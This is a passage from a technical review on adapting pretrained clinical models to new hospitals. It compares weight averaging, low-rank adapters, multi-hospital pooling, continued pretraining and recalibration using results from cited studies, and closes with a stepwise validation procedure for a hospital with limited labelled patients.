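$$\theta(\alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{pretrained}} + \alpha\,\theta_{\text{fine-tuned}}.$$

Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the pretrained model, and $\alpha = 1$ gives the fine-tuned one. Trying other values needs no further training, so the hospital can test several in minutes.

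The two-input example from the discussion of distortion shows why averaging can work. Full fine-tuning ended with $v = 0.786$ and $b_1 = 1.272$, which gave the right prediction for local patients but predicted 0.786 instead of 1 for a patient elsewhere. The pretrained network with a properly fitted output layer has $v = 1$ and $b_1 = 1$. Averaging the two sets of weights gives $v = 0.893$ and $b_1 = 1.136$, so the prediction is 1.014 for local patients and 0.893 for the patient elsewhere. This halves the error for the patient elsewhere and adds an error of 1.4% for local patients.

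It also shows that averaging fails if the starting model's output layer is unfitted. With $v = 0$ in that layer, the halfway model has $v = 0.393$ and predicts 0.446 for local patients. *Rethinking Weight Decay for Robust Fine-Tuning of Foundation Models* (2024) limits the method to models that can already do the task without tuning. A self-supervised ECG model can't do that, but the hospital could first fit an output layer on the frozen network and use the result as the "before" model.

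Researchers have tested averaging fine-tuned and pretrained weights mainly on photographs. In *Semantic Capability Acquisition and Specialization During Vision-Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2026), one fine-tuned model scored 91.1 on the birds it had trained on and 71.6 on a held-out bird collection. Averaging its weights equally with the pretrained weights raised these scores to 91.5 and 82.3. *Robust and Efficient Finetuning of Vision Foundation Models via Implicit Ensembling* (2025) found a benefit on one image benchmark where the pretrained model was already strong, but none on wildlife-camera photographs, where it was poor. Equal averaging is not always best. *Large Pretraining Datasets Don't Guarantee Robustness after Fine-Tuning in Image Classification* (2024) tested mixing proportions from 0.1 to 0.9 and found that two of its pretrained models did much better with very little of the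 fine-tuned weights.

There appears to be no published test of weight averaging on clinical time series. Any group with a second hospital's data could run one in an afternoon.

### Low-rank adapters

Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes a pretrained weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a small correction to it. *A Hybrid CNN--State-Space--Attention Backbone with Joint-Embedding Predictive Pretraining for 12-Lead ECG Classification* (2026) writes the adapted matrix as

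$$W = W_0 + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

where $A$ has $r$ rows, $B$ has $r$ columns, and $\alpha$ is now a scaling factor. The paper uses $r = 32$ and $\alpha = 128$, and trains the output layer in the ordinary way.

A 768 by 768 matrix has 589,824 weights, while a correction with $r = 16$ has $2 \times 16 \times 768$, or 24,576. Do and colleagues corrected two matrices in each of the 12 blocks, which adds about 590,000 weights to a classifier that has roughly as many. Removing the corrections restores the original model, so one shared network could serve several hospitals, each with its own small file of corrections.

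LoRA's clinical results are disappointing. It scored 0.820 in the table above, slightly below the same type of classifier on a frozen network. This is odd because a LoRA model with its corrections set to zero is identical to the frozen network. Either the training settings were poor or the corrections overfitted, and Do and colleagues report only one configuration. *CE-SSL* (2024) also describes plain low-rank updates as inadequate for ECGs, and randomly switches corrections off during training to improve them.

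How well LoRA works seems to depend on the pretrained model. *EEG-FM-Bench* (2025) compared it with frozen networks and full fine-tuning on four EEG foundation models. Full fine-tuning performed best on most datasets, and LoRA came close only for models that had gained a lot from pretraining. *Generalized Prompt Tuning* (2024) adapted MOMENT, a general time-series model, to healthcare data and got a squared error of 3.11 with LoRA and 3.20 with full fine-tuning, but the difference was smaller than the spread between runs. These results don't show whether a LoRA model holds up better at an outside hospital than a fully fine-tuned one.

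### Tuning on several hospitals at once

To pool data from several hospitals, researchers convert all the records to the same variables and units, train one model on all but one hospital, and test it on the hospital left out. The largest test of pooling is in *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications*, which used 334,812 intensive care stays from four sources in the United States, the Netherlands and Switzerland. Its networks started from random weights, so its results are only indirect evidence about fine-tuning.

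AUROC fell by up to 0.21 when models trained on one source were tested on another. Models trained on three sources and tested on the fourth usually matched the best single-source model, which is useful because a hospital can't know in advance which single source would suit its patients.

However, pooling did not match local training. For predicting death, the pooled model scored 0.833 on the Boston data and 0.791 on the Swiss data, while the local models scored 0.861 and 0.842. For kidney injury on the Swiss data, the pooled model scored 0.683 and the local one 0.826. The study also tested five training algorithms designed to make models generalise, but none consistently beat ordinary pooled training. One raised the Swiss kidney score to 0.754 but cut the score on the US multi-hospital data from 0.804 to 0.656.

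Pooling data from several hospitals can give worse results for a hospital with unusual patients, as it did with the boosted trees for Zigong. Pooling seems fairly safe when the sites are similar. Galanty and colleagues' model lost almost no performance on the public ECGs they kept in the training mix. A hospital can copy this approach by including a public collection in its own fine-tuning.

### Continued pretraining on the hospital's unlabelled records

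In continued pretraining, the hospital resumes the model's self-supervised training on its own archive before using any labels. Guo, Fries and colleagues (2023) tested this in *A Multi-Center Study on the Adaptability of a Shared Foundation Model*, using a model pretrained to predict the next code in a patient's hospital record, which is a sequence of coded events such as diagnoses, drugs and laboratory tests. The model has 141 million weights and was pretrained on the records of 2.57 million patients at Stanford Medicine.

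The team moved it to the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto (SickKids) and to MIMIC-IV from Boston. They chose eight outcomes, including death in hospital, a stay of at least seven days, and dangerously low blood sugar. At each hospital they compared:

- gradient-boosted trees trained on counts of local events;
- the Stanford model, frozen, with a local logistic regression on top;
- the Stanford model after continued pretraining on local records, again frozen, with the same kind of output layer;
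- a model of the same design that they pretrained from scratch on the local archive.

Each cell gives the mean AUROC over the eight outcomes for the trees, the frozen Stanford model, and the Stanford model with continued pretraining.

| Labelled examples | SickKids | MIMIC-IV |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.575 / 0.738 / 0.770 | 0.559 / 0.676 / 0.739 |
| 128 | 0.752 / 0.820 / 0.850 | 0.710 / 0.758 / 0.798 |
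| 1,024 | 0.809 / 0.835 / 0.860 | 0.775 / 0.768 / 0.807 |
| All | 0.855 / 0.880 / 0.901 | 0.807 / 0.828 / 0.848 |

With 128 labels, the model with continued pretraining came within 0.01 of trees trained on all 27,000 to 31,000 or so local admissions. The label efficiency ratio is therefore around 0.005, the lowest for any move between hospitals in this literature, even though the trees are a strong baseline. Without continued pretraining, the model's advantage was smaller, and on MIMIC-IV the trees caught up at 512 to 1,024 examples.

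Half of the 128 examples were positive, but only 0.6% of the SickKids patients died, so finding 64 deaths would take about 11,000 admissions. The team also kept the full validation sets, which included about 5,700 admissions at SickKids. This hardly matters for mortality, because deaths cost nothing to label, but a hospital paying experts to read ECGs would need more than 128 readings to assemble such a set.

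Continued pretraining also needed fewer unlabelled records. With 10% of the SickKids archive or 40% of the MIMIC-IV archive, its results did not differ significantly from those of a local model pretrained on the full archive. The paper's claim of 60% to 90% fewer records comes from this comparison. These fractions still amount to about 160,000 patients in Toronto and 116,000 in Boston, and a small hospital has no archive of that size.

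The method also did worse in some comparisons. For example, in predicting long stays at SickKids, the adapted Stanford model scored 0.839 and trees scored 0.866. Length of stay probably depends on local discharge habits, which counts of local events capture well.

Guo and colleagues did not test the adapted models back at Stanford, so the study did not measure forgetting. They tested the Toronto and Boston models at each other's hospitals, where both did worse than the Stanford model. They attribute the Stanford model's advantage to Stanford's larger and more varied population, which included a children's hospital.

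For ECGs, Do and colleagues isolated the effect of continued pretraining. With the top five blocks trained, ECG-FM scored 0.850 after continued pretraining and 0.839 without it. The team continued pretraining on the same recordings that it later used with labels, so a hospital with a large extra archive might gain more. All of the ECGs came from one health system, and the team did not test the model on outside data.

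### When the classifier moves too

Guo and colleagues always trained the output layer at the new hospital. Burkhart, Ramadan and colleagues (2025), in *Foundation models for electronic health records*, tested output layers trained at the old one. They pretrained a network and trained classifiers on Boston records from MIMIC-IV, then applied them at the University of Chicago Medical Center to admissions from the first two years of the COVID-19 pandemic. They then fine-tuned further on 6,997 Chicago hospitalisations, with another 4,570 for validation. The table gives AUROCs.

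| Outcome | Boston, tuned in Boston | Chicago, frozen network with Boston classifier | Chicago, tuned in Boston | Chicago, tuned in Boston, then Chicago |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.910 | 0.878 | 0.914 | 0.892 |
| Stay of 7 days or more | 0.789 | 0.651 | 0.750 | 0.727 |
| Intensive care after 24 hours | 0.795 | 0.529 | 0.615 | 0.766 |
| Ventilation after 24 hours | 0.867 | 0.610 | 0.675 | 0.808 |

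A classifier from Boston ranked patients in Chicago by risk of death about as well as it did in Boston, but it was almost useless there for predicting admission to intensive care. Death is the same outcome at every hospital, whereas admission to intensive care depends on beds and triage rules, which the pandemic also changed.

Full fine-tuning in Boston improved all four Chicago scores, by 0.036 to 0.099. Distortion would be expected to lower them, so this is some of the better evidence that changing the pretrained layers can improve predictions for patients elsewhere.

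Local fine-tuning then improved predictions a lot for two outcomes and worsened them by about 0.02 for the other two. The Chicago training patients were first admitted between 1 March and 5 April 2020, and about 150 of their hospitalisations ended in death. A model that already predicts death well has little to gain from 150 deaths in an exceptional month. Burkhart and colleagues tuned a separate model for each outcome, so a hospital in this position could keep the Boston model for death and use the Chicago-tuned one for ventilation. They did not test the Chicago-tuned models in Boston.

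### Recalibration

Sometimes a model ranks a new hospital's patients well but misestimates their risks or flags too many or too few of them. Recalibration changes only the probability scale or the cut-off, so the patients' order, the AUROC and the pretrained weights stay the same.

The cheapest version needs no labelled recordings, only the share of patients with the condition. Let $p$ be the model's risk, $b$ the share of positive cases in its training data, and $b'$ the share at the new hospital. The corrected risk is

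$$p' = \frac{p\,k}{p\,k + 1 - p}, \qquad k = \frac{b'/(1-b')}{b/(1-b)}.$$

Guo and colleagues used this formula with $b = 0.5$, because they had trained on equal numbers of positive and negative examples. For death in hospital, a raw risk of 90% becomes about 5% at SickKids, where 0.6% of patients died, and about 25% in MIMIC-IV, where 3.6% did.

The formula assumes that sick patients look the same at both hospitals and only their proportion differs. If a different ECG machine shifts all the scores, the new hospital has to fit the correction to labelled local patients. Logistic recalibration fits two numbers, a shift and a stretch of the log-odds. Isotonic regression can fit any rising step function, which makes it more flexible, but it needs more patients and can give patients with similar scores the same risk. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* fitted isotonic regression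 to patients from the training hospitals, and its pooled models still often overestimated risk at the new hospital.

Choosing a new cut-off requires labelled positive cases. If the hospital wants to catch 80% of them, the estimate of the share caught has a standard error of about 6 percentage points with 50 positive cases and about 3 with 200.

Researchers can mistake the effect of a shifted cut-off for a better model. When Do and colleagues dropped most of the all-negative ECGs from training, F1 at a fixed cut-off of 0.5 rose from 0.369 to 0.410, but AUROC fell from 0.850 to 0.842. Lowering the original model's cut-off might have raised F1 as much without reducing AUROC. Recalibration can't improve the Boston-tuned model's AUROC of 0.615 for intensive care in Chicago, because the ranking itself is poor.

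### A procedure for a hospital with N labelled patients

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 labelled patients, 100 of whom have the condition. The steps are the same for other sample sizes, but the standard errors change.

1. Divide patients, not recordings, into five groups with 20 positive cases each. Train on four groups, test on the fifth, and rotate. A single test group would give an AUROC of 0.80 a standard error of about 0.06, larger than most differences between methods. Pooled over all five groups it is about 0.03, and lower still for the difference between two models on the same patients. With many thousands of patients, a single test set made up of the most recent ones is better, because it resembles future use.

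2. Pick the candidates. They should include the unadapted model with recalibration (if it has an output for the condition), boosted trees or a compact network trained from scratch, head-only tuning, and head-first tuning of all layers with low learning rates. Averaging the last two costs almost nothing extra. Continued pretraining belongs on the list only if the hospital has a large archive. Give every method the same number of attempts at finding good settings.

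3. Draw the learning curve. From each set of 800 training patients, take nested subsets of 100, 200, 400 and 800, and repeat with five random orderings. That is 100 training runs per method, which is trivial for head-only tuning and a few days of computing for a large network. Take the validation patients from inside each subset. A fifth of the smallest subset contains only two positive cases, too few to choose a stopping point, so at that size use settings fixed in advance on a public dataset cut down to 100 patients.

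4. Read the curve at the right-hand end. If the last doubling raised the AUROC by less than 0.01, labelling another 1,000 patients is probably not worth the money. If the from-scratch curve is still closing on the fine-tuned one, the break-even size may be near, but extend the curves by one doubling at most. When two methods are within the noise, choose the one that changes fewer pretrained weights.

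5. Retrain the chosen method on all the patients, then fix the weights, the preprocessing and the cut-off. *Cardiac MRI-informed electrocardiography enables biologically grounded cardiomyopathy detection* (2026) is a good model for this. Its developers chose the cut-off on validation patients at the tuning hospital and kept it for every outside hospital in the main analysis.

6. Test at a second hospital that contributed nothing to the fine-tuning and, if possible, nothing to the pretraining. It should belong to a different health system. *A Vision Transformer for ECG-Based Detection of Left Ventricular Systolic Dysfunction* (2026) held out three whole sites, but each belonged to a health system that had also supplied training patients, and 8.7% of patients had the condition in both groups. That is an easier test than most hospitals will face. Aim for at least 100 positive cases.

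7. Score all the candidates there, including the unadapted model, and report AUROC, AUPRC with the share of positive cases, a calibration plot, and the share of cases caught at the fixed cut-off. If the second hospital has enough labels, also train a model on its own patients. *From Single-Hospital to Multi-Centre Applications* explains why. A sepsis model scored 0.749 at home and 0.769 in Boston, which looks like perfect transfer until one sees that a Boston model scored 0.824.

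8. Score the models again on a public dataset that the original model handled well. Comparing the unadapted and fine-tuned models there measures forgetting directly, and it needs no new labels.

If the fine-tuned model failed only on calibration at the second hospital, the team can share it with instructions for recalibrating it. If it ranked patients worse than head-only tuning did, the team can share the head-only version or a weight average and keep the fully tuned model for local use. If a model trained from scratch beat them all, the pretrained network was a poor choice for this task. Results from one outside hospital may not be enough to choose a model, since Yu and colleagues found that the ranking of their pretrained models reversed in some outside cohorts. Once results from the second hospital have changed which model the team shares, that hospital's patients have become validation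 data, so the final model needs to be tested at a third hospital.
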